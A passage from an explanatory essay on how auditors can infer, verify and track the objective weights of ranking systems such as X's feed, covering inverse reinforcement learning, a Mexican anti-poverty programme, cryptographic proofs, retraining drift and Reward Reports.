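An auditor wants to find w. On a normal day the controller can choose between plans A, B and C, and it picks B.

| Plan | Comfort | Saving | Score | Score at w = 0.45 | Score at w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 + 8w | 4.60 | 5.40 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 + w | 5.45 | 5.55 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6w | 5.30 | 4.70 |
| E (new) | 7.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 + 4w | 5.20 | 5.60 |

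B beats A only if w is below 4/7, and it beats C only if w is above 3/7. The auditor learns that w lies between about 0.43 and 0.57, so a point of comfort is worth between 0.75 and 1.33 points of saving. Watching the controller pick B from the same three plans for another year would not narrow this range.

Then the building gets a new heat pump, which makes plan E possible. A controller with w = 0.45 still picks B, but one with w = 0.55 switches to E. These two controllers would have behaved identically all year, so the auditor could not have determined from the year's records which one the building had.

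An auditor who can choose which plans to offer will estimate w much more precisely. B and E tie when w is 8/15, or about 0.53, so offering both shows which side of that value w is on. If the auditor keeps offering pairs that tie at the middle of the remaining range, each choice halves the range, and ten choices make it about a thousand times narrower. An auditor with a copy of the controller and a simulator could do this, but one studying a social media feed usually can't, because the platform decides which posts compete.

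The auditor also needs to know how each option performs on every objective. In a feed, these values are the predictor's outputs, which users can't see. Suppose X halved its report weight from −234 to −117, and its predictor doubled the probability of a report for every post. Every post would keep the same score, so nobody could detect the change from the feed, however long they watched it.

A constraint can also look like a weight. The seller in the earlier pricing example could have charged €50 because it gave buyers' savings a weight of 0.4 or because of a price cap. An auditor who returned in the busy season could tell which, since the capped seller would still charge €50 and the other would charge €57.50. Observing a system under different conditions often helps in this way, and reinforcement learning researchers have worked out how much it can help.

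### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from the behaviour of someone or something pursuing it. This is harder than the heating example because each action affects later rewards as well as the current one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from Stuart Russell's 1998 observation that even perfect information about the best behaviour does not identify the reward. For instance, a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

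There are also less trivial examples. Suppose a controller gets these extra points every hour on top of its ordinary reward.

| Change during the hour | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Cold house becomes warm | +4.5 |
| Warm house stays warm | −0.5 |
| Warm house becomes cold | −5 |
| Cold house stays cold | 0 |

Suppose also that the controller has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it counts a point one hour from now as 0.9 of a point now. If a cold house warms up and stays warm, the controller gains 4.5 points and then loses half a point every hour, and these losses, once discounted, add up to 4.5. If the house warms up and cools again an hour later, the controller gains 4.5 points and then loses 5, which are discounted to 4.5. The extra points cancel out for every plan, so they never affect which plan is best.

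The general form of such a reward is

extra = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any number attached to each state. In the table, Φ is 5 for a warm house and 0 for a cold one. When the extras are added up over time, everything cancels except the value of Φ at the start, which no plan can change. An auditor who worked from behaviour alone could not rule out this reward, even though it appears to punish the controller for keeping a house warm.

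Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover a reward, apart from a constant, from behaviour under that reward with two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. In the example, the extra reward would no longer cancel out at a discount factor of 0.5. A house that warmed up and stayed warm would gain 4.5 points and lose only half a point in total, so the extra reward would encourage heating. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a second environment does not help if some false reward differs from the true one only by extra rewards that cancel out in both environments.

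The result also depends on how the system makes decisions. Cao and colleagues assume entropy regularisation, which rewards the system for keeping its choices partly random. Such a system takes better actions more often than worse ones, and the frequencies show how much better they are. If a controller always takes the best action, its choices show only which action is best.

An auditor could rarely arrange the second observation without the operator's help. A heating controller trained in Brussels won't behave optimally in Phoenix, so the operator would have to train another one for Phoenix with the same reward.

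Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. They work out how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data, such as demonstrations of good behaviour or comparisons between two courses of action. They also ask whether the ambiguity matters for the intended use. A resident could ignore it when predicting what the controller in the last example will do in the same house, but not when trying to learn what its designers wanted to achieve.

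These results apply when the reward could be almost anything. If an operator has disclosed that its reward is minus the energy used minus w times the discomfort, the auditor only has to find w and can ignore the extra terms that cancel out. Publishing a formula without its numbers, as X did in January 2026, makes this kind of audit easier, though X's hidden predictor would still hinder it.

### The weights implied by a Mexican anti-poverty programme

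In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) recovered weights from real decisions under unusually good conditions. They studied PROGRESA, a programme that the Mexican government launched in 1997 to give cash to poor households if the children attended school or the family saw a doctor regularly. The payments averaged 197 pesos a month, then about $20. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on traits such as income, housing and occupation.

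A programme might rank one group above another because that group benefits more from the money, or because the government cares more about it. If one group would gain twice as much from a payment as another but the programme ranks them equally, the ranking implies that a unit of gain counts half as much in the first group as in the second. An auditor needs to know how much each group gains to tell the two explanations apart.

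PROGRESA had the necessary data because it began with an experiment. Of 506 villages, officials chose 320 at random to join in 1998, and the other 186 joined in 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compared the two sets of villages, using a machine-learning method called a causal forest to estimate how the effect differed between households. They looked at three outcomes, which were household consumption, children's sick days and missed school days. They then assumed that the programme valued helping a household at

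μ·(gain in consumption + λ1·change in missed school days + λ2·change in sick days + C)

where μ is a weight that depends on the type of household, λ1 and λ2 are weights on the other two outcomes, and C is the value of helping a household regardless of the measured effects. Officials' rankings contain some errors, so no set of weights will explain every one. The researchers therefore chose the weights that made the actual ranking of 6,642 households with children most likely.

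| Characteristic | Effect on a household's priority | Implied weight on its gains |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous head of household | 47% higher | 11.7% lower |
| Each additional member | 14% higher | 5.7% higher |
| Each 1% of extra income | About 0.25% lower | 0.14% lower |

The programme gave less weight to indigenous households' gains, even though it ranked those households higher. They gained much more from the programme than other households did, so if it had weighted every household's gains equally, being indigenous would have multiplied a household's priority by about 4.2 instead of 1.47. Anyone looking only at who got the money would have concluded that the programme favoured indigenous households. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4% to 19% for the reduction in weight, so the direction of this result is fairly secure.

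The weights on outcomes are much less certain. The ranking is consistent with valuing a day of school at anything up to 36% of a day's consumption, with a best estimate of 3%. The best estimate for preventing a sick day is negative, which would imply a preference for children to be ill, and the upper end of the range is only 2% of a day's consumption. In a 2021 survey, Mexican residents valued preventing a sick day at 34%. This suggests that the programme gave children's health less weight than the public would have, but neither estimate is precise.

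The Mexican government's statisticians designed the score to identify households with low incomes, and they had no estimates of how much each group would gain. The implied 11.7% discount on indigenous families therefore does not show that anyone in the government chose it. Björkegren and colleagues say that a policymaker with mistaken beliefs about the effects could end up with implied weights that differ from their actual values, and suggest that such a policymaker could use the results to correct the policy. The implied weights may matter more than the policymaker's values to the people affected, because those weights describe what the programme did.

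The method also treats any outcome that the analyst leaves out of the formula as worthless to the programme. If officials favoured a group that the analyst left out, the method could attribute the preference to income or another characteristic correlated with membership of that group. The method works only if the effects vary. If every household gained equally, the analyst couldn't separate the value of the gains from the value of the people who received them. Nor could the analyst find separate weights for health and consumption if gains in the two always rose and fell together.

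An auditor of a commercial system would struggle to meet these conditions. The auditor needs random variation in who receives the benefit, including among people whom the real rule would turn away. Platforms create such data whenever they run A/B tests, but they rarely share it. When Instacart tested grocery prices, volunteers who compared their baskets could see the price differences, but only Instacart and the retailers could see how sales responded. The volunteers would have needed those sales figures to estimate a weight on shoppers' money.

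### Checking published weights on site

Published weights are easier to disprove than to confirm by observing a system's behaviour. Suppose the company that runs the heating controller says that w is 0.5. With all four plans available, B should then score highest at 5.5, just ahead of E at 5.4, so a controller that picks E can't be using the published weight. If it picks B, w could be 0.5, but it could also be 0.45.

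Reading the published code also doesn't show whether it is the version now running for all users. After the 2023 release, Messing wrote in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that he saw nothing to suggest the published parts weren't authentic, although he found the code highly redacted and incomplete. An expert can notice code that doesn't make sense, but a genuine copy of an old version, or of a version that only some users get, would still make sense.

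The most direct check is for an inspector to examine the running system, either on site or by logging in to the operator's servers. The inspector can compare a digital fingerprint of the running software with that of a copy built from the public code. This would not be enough at X, because the weights are settings that staff can change without replacing the software. The inspector would also have to read the weights the ranking servers are using at the time and the record of recent changes.

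A system may use several sets of weights at once. Companies often test new weights on a small group of users, and Pinterest's newer system chooses from 49 permitted pairs for each request. An inspector would need a list of every set in use and the share of users who get each one. Someone would also have to check for rules that treat particular accounts differently.

An inspection needs the operator's cooperation or a legal power to enter, such as the one behind the audits that EU law requires of the largest platforms. It also needs people who can navigate millions of lines of unfamiliar software. The public then has to trust the inspector, who may be bound by a confidentiality agreement or paid by the operator. The inspector sees the system only as it is during the visit. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cleaned the exhaust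 properly only during testing. Unannounced visits and access to past records would make such deception harder, but even an honest operator may change the weights the week after an inspection.

### Replaying logged decisions

An operator can also log its decisions so that an auditor can check them. For a feed, the log would need to contain the candidate posts, the predictor's outputs for each post, the weights, any later adjustments and the final order. The auditor picks some entries at random, recalculates the order and compares it with what the user saw.

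With such a log, the auditor could even find weights the operator had not disclosed. Suppose a formula has only two terms, for likes and replies, and the log contains these posts.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Each post gives one equation, and the only weights that satisfy both equations are 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. X's formula has about sixty predictions, so about sixty posts would be enough, as long as each adds information that the others don't. This avoids the ambiguity of inverse optimisation because the auditor can see the score and the numbers that went into it. The auditor would have to use the scores from before X's adjustments, such as the 0.75 discount for strangers' posts, or reverse those adjustments first.

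Replaying a decision can confirm the arithmetic in the log but not that the log is genuine, since an operator could rank posts with one set of weights and log another. If volunteers save their feeds, as Instacart's volunteers did with their baskets, the auditor can check that the logged order matches the order the volunteers saw. An operator that logged false weights would then have to invent predictions that produce that order with those weights. It could do that for a few posts, but it would be harder to keep the invented predictions consistent with how often people actually like and report posts.

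The auditor would have to run the predictor on the same inputs to catch invented predictions directly. X's predictor scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the auditor could check one post at a time. But outsiders have neither the trained predictor nor its inputs. According to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August 2026 code, X also left out how it assembles each user's history of actions. X may have good reasons to withhold some of this, because users' histories are private and a model trained on them can reveal parts of them.

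Full logs would also take a lot of storage. If a feed draws on 2,000 candidates and makes sixty predictions for each, a full log of one request contains 120,000 numbers, so a platform with hundreds of millions of users would keep only a sample. The auditor, not the operator, should choose which requests it includes.

### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography lets outsiders check a ranking without seeing the model. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from all the numbers in the model. The string doesn't reveal those numbers, but the operator can't later pretend that a different model matches it. When the system ranks a post, the operator can issue a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets anyone confirm that the committed model produced this score from this input without learning anything else about the model.

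In April 2023, soon after Twitter released its ranking code, Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to verify Twitter's ranker in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*. By publishing a cryptographic commitment to the model and proofs of its scores, Twitter could have kept the trained parameters secret and still let users check that it had scored their posts with the same model as everyone else's.

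In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica, Kang and colleagues extend the idea to training with ZKAUDIT. The operator commits to its training data and the trained model, and proves that training on this data produced this model. An auditor can then ask questions about either, for example whether the data contains a certain copyrighted work, and the operator replies with an answer and a proof that it is correct. The operator has to reveal the model's structure, but can hide its parameters and data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAUDIT on image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

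Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so a large platform could not practically prove every score in every feed. It could instead prove the scores in a random sample of feeds. If an operator used the wrong weights for 1% of feeds, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The operator must commit to what it showed people before it learns which feeds the auditor has chosen. Otherwise it could correct the results in those feeds and prove the corrected version.

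A proof covers only the calculation and can't show that the inputs were true. An operator could feed the model a false history for a user and then prove that the model had ranked the posts correctly for that history. ZKAUDIT has the same weakness at the training stage, since an operator could commit to made-up data. If a filter removed a post before ranking, there would be no score to prove.

Commitments also hide the weights, which are what this kind of audit is meant to examine. A valid proof shows a user that the weights didn't change from one post to the next, but not whether a report counts for 10 likes or 468. X has already published its objective weights, so it could combine the two methods by keeping those weights public, committing only to the predictor, and proving that the final score is the published weighted sum of the predictor's outputs. Adding up sixty terms is a small calculation,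 so almost all of the computation would go into proving that the predictor ran correctly.

Even then, X's priorities could be hidden in the predictor. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, wrote that earlier versions of the code had openly shown preferences for Elon Musk's posts, but that a trained model now controls the selection. If that model overestimated the probabilities for some authors' posts, every proof would still be valid and every weight would still match the published list. To find such a bias, an auditor would have to compare the predictions for different groups of authors with what users then did. ZKAUDIT's design lets auditors ask this kind of question about a hidden model, if the operator agrees to answer.

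### X's promise of outside reviewers

In a post on 15 July 2026, reproduced by Rudra (2026), Musk wrote that X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review. He added that X would invite third-party reviewers to examine the running system and "confirm that the open source code is what is running". Ten days later, the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reported a second post in which Musk said all the code would be open and audited by third parties the following month. At that point X had not named an auditor or described how an audit would work.

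Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, was sceptical because Musk released code in 2023, promised regular updates and didn't deliver them.

X published the feed's ranking code and weights on 13 August, with the omissions described earlier. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch, as quoted by Slashdot, that people outside the company could run some of the systems, including the ranker. This lets researchers study how the weights work. But they would be using the small demonstration predictor, whose outputs will differ from the real one's. If their ranking didn't match somebody's feed, they couldn't tell whether X was using different weights or just a better predictor.

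Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, cites TechCrunch's report that some unnamed academics had seen the code before its release. This is the closest thing to an outside review that X has reported, but seeing the code in advance doesn't show what the servers are running. Social Media Today's account of the release mentions no check of the live system. By early December 2026, almost four months after the release and more than three months after Musk's own deadline, there was still no public sign of one. So far X has only partly kept its promise to publish the code and apparently hasn't kept its promise of verification.

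Users noticed the gap straight away. One Slashdot commenter expected the public code to be broadly genuine but to omit the "levers" that staff can pull on a live system. There is no evidence that X runs anything other than the code it publishes. It has also improved its record on updates since 2023, releasing several new versions since August.

Even when X updates its public code often, outside readers can't answer some questions about how the ranking works. X labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and its documentation says that predicted replies to these posts don't count in the ranking. Peter Mick, who reviews every release with the help of the AI model Claude, examined this rule in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* after an update in late November or early December. He couldn't confirm that the rule was in force, because the last switch controlling it isn't in the public code. He guessed that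 it was, because the system now looks up the labels of 200 posts each time it builds a feed, which X would be unlikely to do without a reason. A reviewer with access to X's servers could check the switch directly.

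## Whether weights stay stable under retraining

An inspector who confirms a platform's weights can't assume that the feed will treat people the same way even a few days later, because the platform may have retrained its predictor without changing the weights. A published weight can be stable in three senses: the number stays the same, its effective weight stays the same, or the system keeps making the same decisions. Keeping the number the same doesn't guarantee stability in the other two senses.

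Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) before retraining | Score before | P(reply) after retraining | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 0.225 |

The retrained predictor forecasts more replies to B, so B overtakes A even though no weight has changed. The effective weight of replies has grown too. Before retraining, the two posts' like terms differed by 0.10 and their reply terms by 0.05. The reply terms now differ by 0.125, so replies affect the order of these posts more than likes do.

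A smaller change would not have altered the order. The posts tie when B's reply probability is 0.03, so a rise to 0.029 would have almost doubled the effective weight of replies and still kept A in front. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Steer*, make the same point about rankings at Shopee, where scores can drift without any effect until two items' scores cross. Decisions can also change even if effective weights stay the same. If the new predictor's reply forecasts vary as much as the old one's but are high for different posts, readers will see different posts.

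B deserves its new place only if the forecast is right. If B really has a 3.5% chance of a reply, the platform still counts one reply as ten likes, and only its forecast for B has improved. If the true chance is still 2%, B gets 0.175 points for 0.02 expected replies, which is 8.75 points per reply, or 17.5 likes. The published exchange rate therefore holds only if the predictor is calibrated, meaning that replies forecast at 2% happen about 2% of the time.

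### Why a retrained predictor gives different answers

Engineers often judge a new ranking model by its AUC, which measures how well it puts likely outcomes above unlikely ones. Multiplying every prediction by 0.95 leaves the AUC unchanged, but in a weighted sum it has the same effect as cutting the weight on the predicted objective by 5%. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommender whose new model raised AUC from 0.7737 to 0.7789 but made biased predictions. Even after one correction, its predictions added up to only about 95% of the observed total. The same bias in a reply predictor would turn a published weight of 5 into an effective weight of about 4.8.

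A predictor that is accurate on average can also overestimate the posts people see. Suppose 1,000 posts each have a 2% chance of a reply, and the forecasts are scattered between 1% and 3%. The average forecast is correct, but the feed shows the posts with the highest forecasts, which are close to 3%. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani and Joshi, 2026) traced this kind of error in advertising at Microsoft to selection rather than a faulty model. Recalibrating the scores at the point of decision reduced the error by 60% to 80% in a live test. Such corrections make the forecasts more accurate, but they also change how much each weight counts. Platforms can make them in many places. *Isotonic Layer* (2026) describes separate calibration systems for different tasks and groups of users, and Instagram's recommendations use more than 1,000 models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025).

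New data also changes the forecasts. He, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* that the video platform Kuaishou trains one of its rankers continually on more than ten billion samples a day. Narayanan wrote in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that two models with the same data usually behave more alike than two with the same algorithm. Zhou and colleagues write that companies often refresh the ranker but keep the weights fixed for long periods, which can leave the weights out of date. An operator may therefore have to change the weights to keep its priorities the same.

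Preventing the predictor from changing would make it less able to adapt to new data. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) compares how well recommenders retain old patterns and adapt to new ones. In preliminary tests on data from the book site Goodreads, a simple method based on similar users was more stable than two alternatives but adapted less.

Two training runs on the same data can differ too, because training involves random choices that depend on a starting number called a seed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the wider problem that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well in tests but behave differently in use. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) reports a recent example from drug research, in which the same model was trained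 with three seeds. Average precision on the test data stayed between 0.908 and 0.922, but the three models proposed different candidates for laboratory testing. Tied scores didn't explain this, because breaking ties differently within one model left its list almost unchanged. The equivalent in a feed would be training runs that produce the same average quality but give the audience to different writers.

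Evidence from recommenders is harder to interpret because papers usually report only averages, which don't show whether individual users get the same lists after retraining. Average scores in *TriGen* (2026) varied by at most 0.03 across five seeds on industrial data with millions of interactions. In *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026), an existing model trained with seven different seeds put the right film in its top ten for between 28.4% and 30.5% of 6,040 users. That gap is about twice the average improvement from the paper's new method.

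*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data, can keep forecasts from different seeds close together with high probability. If retraining changed each reply forecast in the example by less than 0.005 and did not change the forecasts for likes, A would stay ahead. But training many copies of a large ranker takes a lot of compute.

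The system's choices also affect the data for the next round of training. People can reply only to posts they see. If a high reply weight fills the feed with arguments, the next predictor will learn from that feed, and writers who want an audience will start more arguments. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of policing software that sends more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, which can amplify racial bias in the records. Pinterest uses random weights for up to 1.25% of feed requests to collect some data that depends less on its current settings. Such small experiments can't show how writers would respond if the whole platform changed its weights.

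### How operators change the weights

Staff also change the weights on purpose, often after A/B tests. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say that managers from several departments traditionally set the weights for advertisements and adjust them by hand as priorities change.

Software can search for the weights instead. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Pantheon*, explain how this works with a simplified version of a live-streaming formula at Kuaishou:

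score = (1 + P(click))^α · (1 + P(long view))^β + γ·P(effective view) + …

Engineers collect millions of past recommendations and look for the values of α, β and γ that maximise

2·(accuracy for clicks) + 5·(accuracy for long views) + …

where accuracy means how well the final score ranks the streams that each user went on to click or watch. They use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next values to try from the results of earlier trials. The 2 and the 5 reflect experts' judgement of business importance, while α, β and γ come out of the search. If the engineers repeat the search after retraining the predictor, α may change although the company's priorities haven't. A list of α, β and γ would then be less informative than the 2 and the 5, though staff also make further adjustments by hand.

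*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a search for weights that must improve measures of whether users come back, without reducing immediate engagement. Like the minimum levels that YouTube's operators set, that condition can stay the same when the weights change.

Shopee has automated the process almost completely. Cheng and colleagues describe the company's agent, Sortify, which is based on a large language model. Staff set the aims and limits for each market, such as a maximum fall of 5% in an index of orders, and rarely change them. In each four-hour cycle, the software tries 5,000 settings of seven ranking parameters, puts the best into use and measures the results on live shoppers. In one country, the effect on the value of goods sold went from −3.6% to +9.2% over seven rounds. In another, after 23 rounds, a week-long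 test showed 4.15% more sales per user and 3.58% more advertising revenue, and Shopee adopted the new settings in full. Because the parameters can change six times a day, a published list of them could be out of date within hours.

The language model corrects the forecasts of how well offline results will carry over to real shoppers, and it multiplies the penalties for breaking the limits by between 0.5 and 2. It does not pick the parameters itself. The penalties partly reflect priorities, and Sortify deploys the results without human intervention. But it stores every observation, calibration update and proposal from the language model in a database, so Shopee already has the material for a detailed change log.

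### Weights that differ for each request

Pinterest's advertising software has 1,000 combinations of weights and can pick a different one for each request. Yang and colleagues found that for users with a history of clicking on advertisements, the software raised the weight on clicks and lowered the weight on conversions, such as purchases. It also lowered the minimum revenue that an advertisement had to bring in.

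The software learned to do this from a reward:

reward = expected revenue + a·P(click) + b·P(click longer than 30 seconds) + c·P(conversion)

Staff set the coefficients a, b and c to 1, 0.5 and 0 for campaigns aimed at clicks, to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for those aimed at conversions, and all three to 0 for those aimed only at being seen. Live tests of three versions of the reward gave these changes compared with manual weights.

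| Reward | Revenue | Click rate | Rate of clicks over 30 seconds | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients for each campaign type | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue and clicks, same coefficients for all campaigns | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

The public would learn more about Pinterest's priorities from these few coefficients than from a list of 1,000 combinations, provided the trained software actually optimises for its reward. But readers would also need the range each coefficient applies to. Yang and colleagues found that training worked better when they rescaled each probability to run from 0 to 1 within a batch. After rescaling, a coefficient applies to the full difference between the least and most likely click in the batch, so a different mix of users can change how much revenue a click is worth.

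Average weights can also mislead. In Pinterest's main feed, the standard weights were 91.6 for saving a post and 9.1 for an impression of a related post. When software chose the weights for each request, the impression weight averaged 11.83. Zhou and colleagues also tested fixed weights set to the software's averages. Saves fell by 0.24% with these fixed weights but rose by 0.12% when the software chose weights for each request. The gains came from using different weights in different situations, and averages don't show that variation.

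Pinterest could publish the permitted ranges for the weights, but these are wide, at 10 to 200 for saves and 1 to 30 for related impressions. With the saves weight fixed at 91.6, raising the related impressions weight from 1 to 30 increases its share of the total score from under 1% to nearly 50%. Publishing the setting that staff use to steer the software would be more informative, because small changes to it had visible effects. Moving it from 0.17 to 0.24 changed the effect on saves from +2.26% to +0.66%, and on related impressions from −0.21% to +0.30%. In another test, staff used different settings for frequent savers, casual users and everyone else, so a disclosure might need three numbers.

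The weight-choosing software keeps running when Pinterest retrains the ranker, as long as the ranker's outputs keep their meaning. If the forecasts shifted substantially, Zhou and colleagues would retrain the weight-choosing software and could go back to fixed weights in the meantime. Until someone notices such a shift, the software may keep choosing weights suited to the old forecasts.

### When a network replaces the formula

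Kuaishou has replaced the formula with neural networks. In its live-streaming service, Pantheon turns signals from inside the ranking model into a single score. The only weights are in the training loss, where they balance errors on clicks, long views, follows and other outcomes. Software adjusts them by comparing a trial model with the current one. If the trial model is better on every objective, it becomes the new baseline. If not, the software slightly raises the weight of the objective that is furthest behind and tries again. A high weight may therefore mean the model predicted an outcome poorly, rather than that Kuaishou values that outcome. Kuaishou expresses its priorities through its choice of objectives and the rule that none may get worse.

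In *Pantheon*, Cao and colleagues also measured how closely the final score followed each forecast before and after the change, which gives a rough idea of the effective weights even when there is no formula. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation for long views fell from 0.210 to 0.141 in one part of the service, while the correlation for follows barely moved, from 0.105 to 0.102. They state that the order of importance stayed exactly the same, but in their figures likes fell just below follows in both parts of the service they examined.

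EMER (He et al.), the network for Kuaishou's short videos, adjusts its training weights for every request. It sets the weight on each objective by dividing the previous model's ranking quality on that objective by the current model's. If quality on comments fell from 0.70 to 0.65, the weight on comments would be 1.08, and the next update would count comments more heavily. In live tests against the old formula, a version with fixed training weights increased watch time by 1.7% but reduced comments by 7.4% and shares by 8.1%. The version with self-adjusting weights increased watch time by 1.5%, comments by 0.7% and shares by 0.3%. *UMRE* (2025), which describes a test on a platform with over 400 million users, also found that self-adjusting weights performed better than manual ones. Fixing the weights so that a published list stays accurate could therefore make a system worse at balancing its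 objectives.

EMER does contain one priority that anybody could understand. It learns from a rule that places videos with several kinds of positive response above those with only one kind, and those with one kind above those with none. Under this rule, a video that someone likes and shares ranks above one that only leads them to follow its creator, though a user might reasonably disagree with that order. The rule may well still be in use, since *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) treats EMER as the fully deployed model on a short-video platform.

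### Facebook's ranking during the 2020 election

Undisclosed changes to a ranking system can also confuse researchers. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study its platforms Facebook and Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, randomly chosen consenting users saw posts in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept the normal algorithm. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm. The researchers concluded that social media algorithms may not be the root cause of problems such as growing polarisation. Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023), his university's school of public affairs, that there was limited evidence of any effect on political attitudes or on behaviour outside the platforms.

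But the normal algorithm changed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Using other data from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. They argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

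If the changes took effect on 3 November, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. A 24% drop on those days would have lowered the algorithmic feed's average by about 13%. Without that drop, the difference between the two feeds would have been roughly 32% instead of 41%. This rough calculation assumes that the changes didn't affect the chronological feed and that both teams used the same measure. In fact, Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. A surge in false claims after the election could also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

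The experiment still gives a valid comparison with the feed as Meta ran it that autumn, because users were randomly assigned to the two groups. The dispute is over whether the result applies to Facebook's algorithm at other times. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results, but they didn't report the 63 changes, so readers couldn't tell that the control group's feed had changed partway through.

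The researchers had registered their plans before the experiment, but platforms don't do the same for changes to their algorithms, and the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could temporarily improve its ranking algorithm because it knows researchers are watching. They don't accuse Meta of doing so, and their senior author, Przemyslaw Grabowicz, told University College Dublin that the team applauded the stricter algorithm.

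The question will come up again because researchers are still publishing results from the same period. In July 2026, another collaboration between Meta and academics reported that most users rarely saw posts from sources that repeatedly spread falsehoods during the 2020 campaign (UTS, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, 2026). A dated list of ranking changes would help readers judge how far that finding applies to today's feeds.

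### Reward Reports and change logs

Gilbert and colleagues propose that operators keep a Reward Report, a document about what a system optimises that they update for as long as it is in use. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), had presented it mainly as something to write before deployment. The later version has six sections:

| Section | Examples of what the operator records |
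|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system; the dates during which the reward applies |
| Optimisation intent | What the reward includes; what staff monitor but left out of it, and why |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests the system affects; how people can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How several terms became one reward; how often each part is retrained |
| Evaluation | Test results; unexpected behaviour in use |
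| System maintenance | When the next update is due; what would trigger an earlier one; a change log |

Triggers for an update might include a safety measure crossing a threshold, or a demand from a group entitled to request an audit. The change log gives the date of each update, the reason for it and what the operator has learned. One worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022. The questions about it include how often Meta would retrain it and who could veto its operation. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends applying the same thinking to other systems that learn from data gathered in use, even if they don't formally use reinforcement learning.

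The template includes a question about combining several terms, which is especially relevant to objective weights. A good answer from Twitter in 2023 would have included the like and reply frequencies that the company left out. The template doesn't specifically require effective weights or the number of decisions an update changed. X's code updates don't show how a retrained predictor changed the feed either.

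An operator could measure this by running the old and new versions on the same fixed sample of past requests. The operator should also run the new predictor with the old weights, and the old predictor with the new weights, to see which change caused the difference. A log entry for the feed at the start of this section might look like the one below, which uses invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
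| Date and reach | 3 March, all users |
| Change | Reply predictor retrained on February's data |
| Objective weights | Like 0.5, reply 5 (no change) |
| Calibration | Forecast replies were 102% of actual replies before, 118% after |
| Effective weights | Replies had half the influence of likes before, 1.25 times after |
| Decisions | 18% of top-ten places went to different posts |
| Live test | Time in the app up 0.4%; reports up 2% |
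| Approval and duration | Head of ranking; permanent |

The calibration row suggests that the platform now overvalues replies, and the live test gives reason to worry about this, although the third row alone would suggest that nothing had happened.

A log of every change at Shopee could have more than 2,000 entries a year. Most people would learn more from the aims and limits that staff set and a monthly summary of the values the software used. Auditors could have the full record. Kuaishou trains continually, so it has no separate versions to list and would need regular snapshots instead. Emergency measures like Facebook's may have to stay confidential for a while so that people who spread falsehoods can't adapt to them immediately. Meta could still have published the dates and purposes of its 63 changes once it had withdrawn them, well before the study came out in 2023.

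## What weights show about alignment that behavioural tests miss

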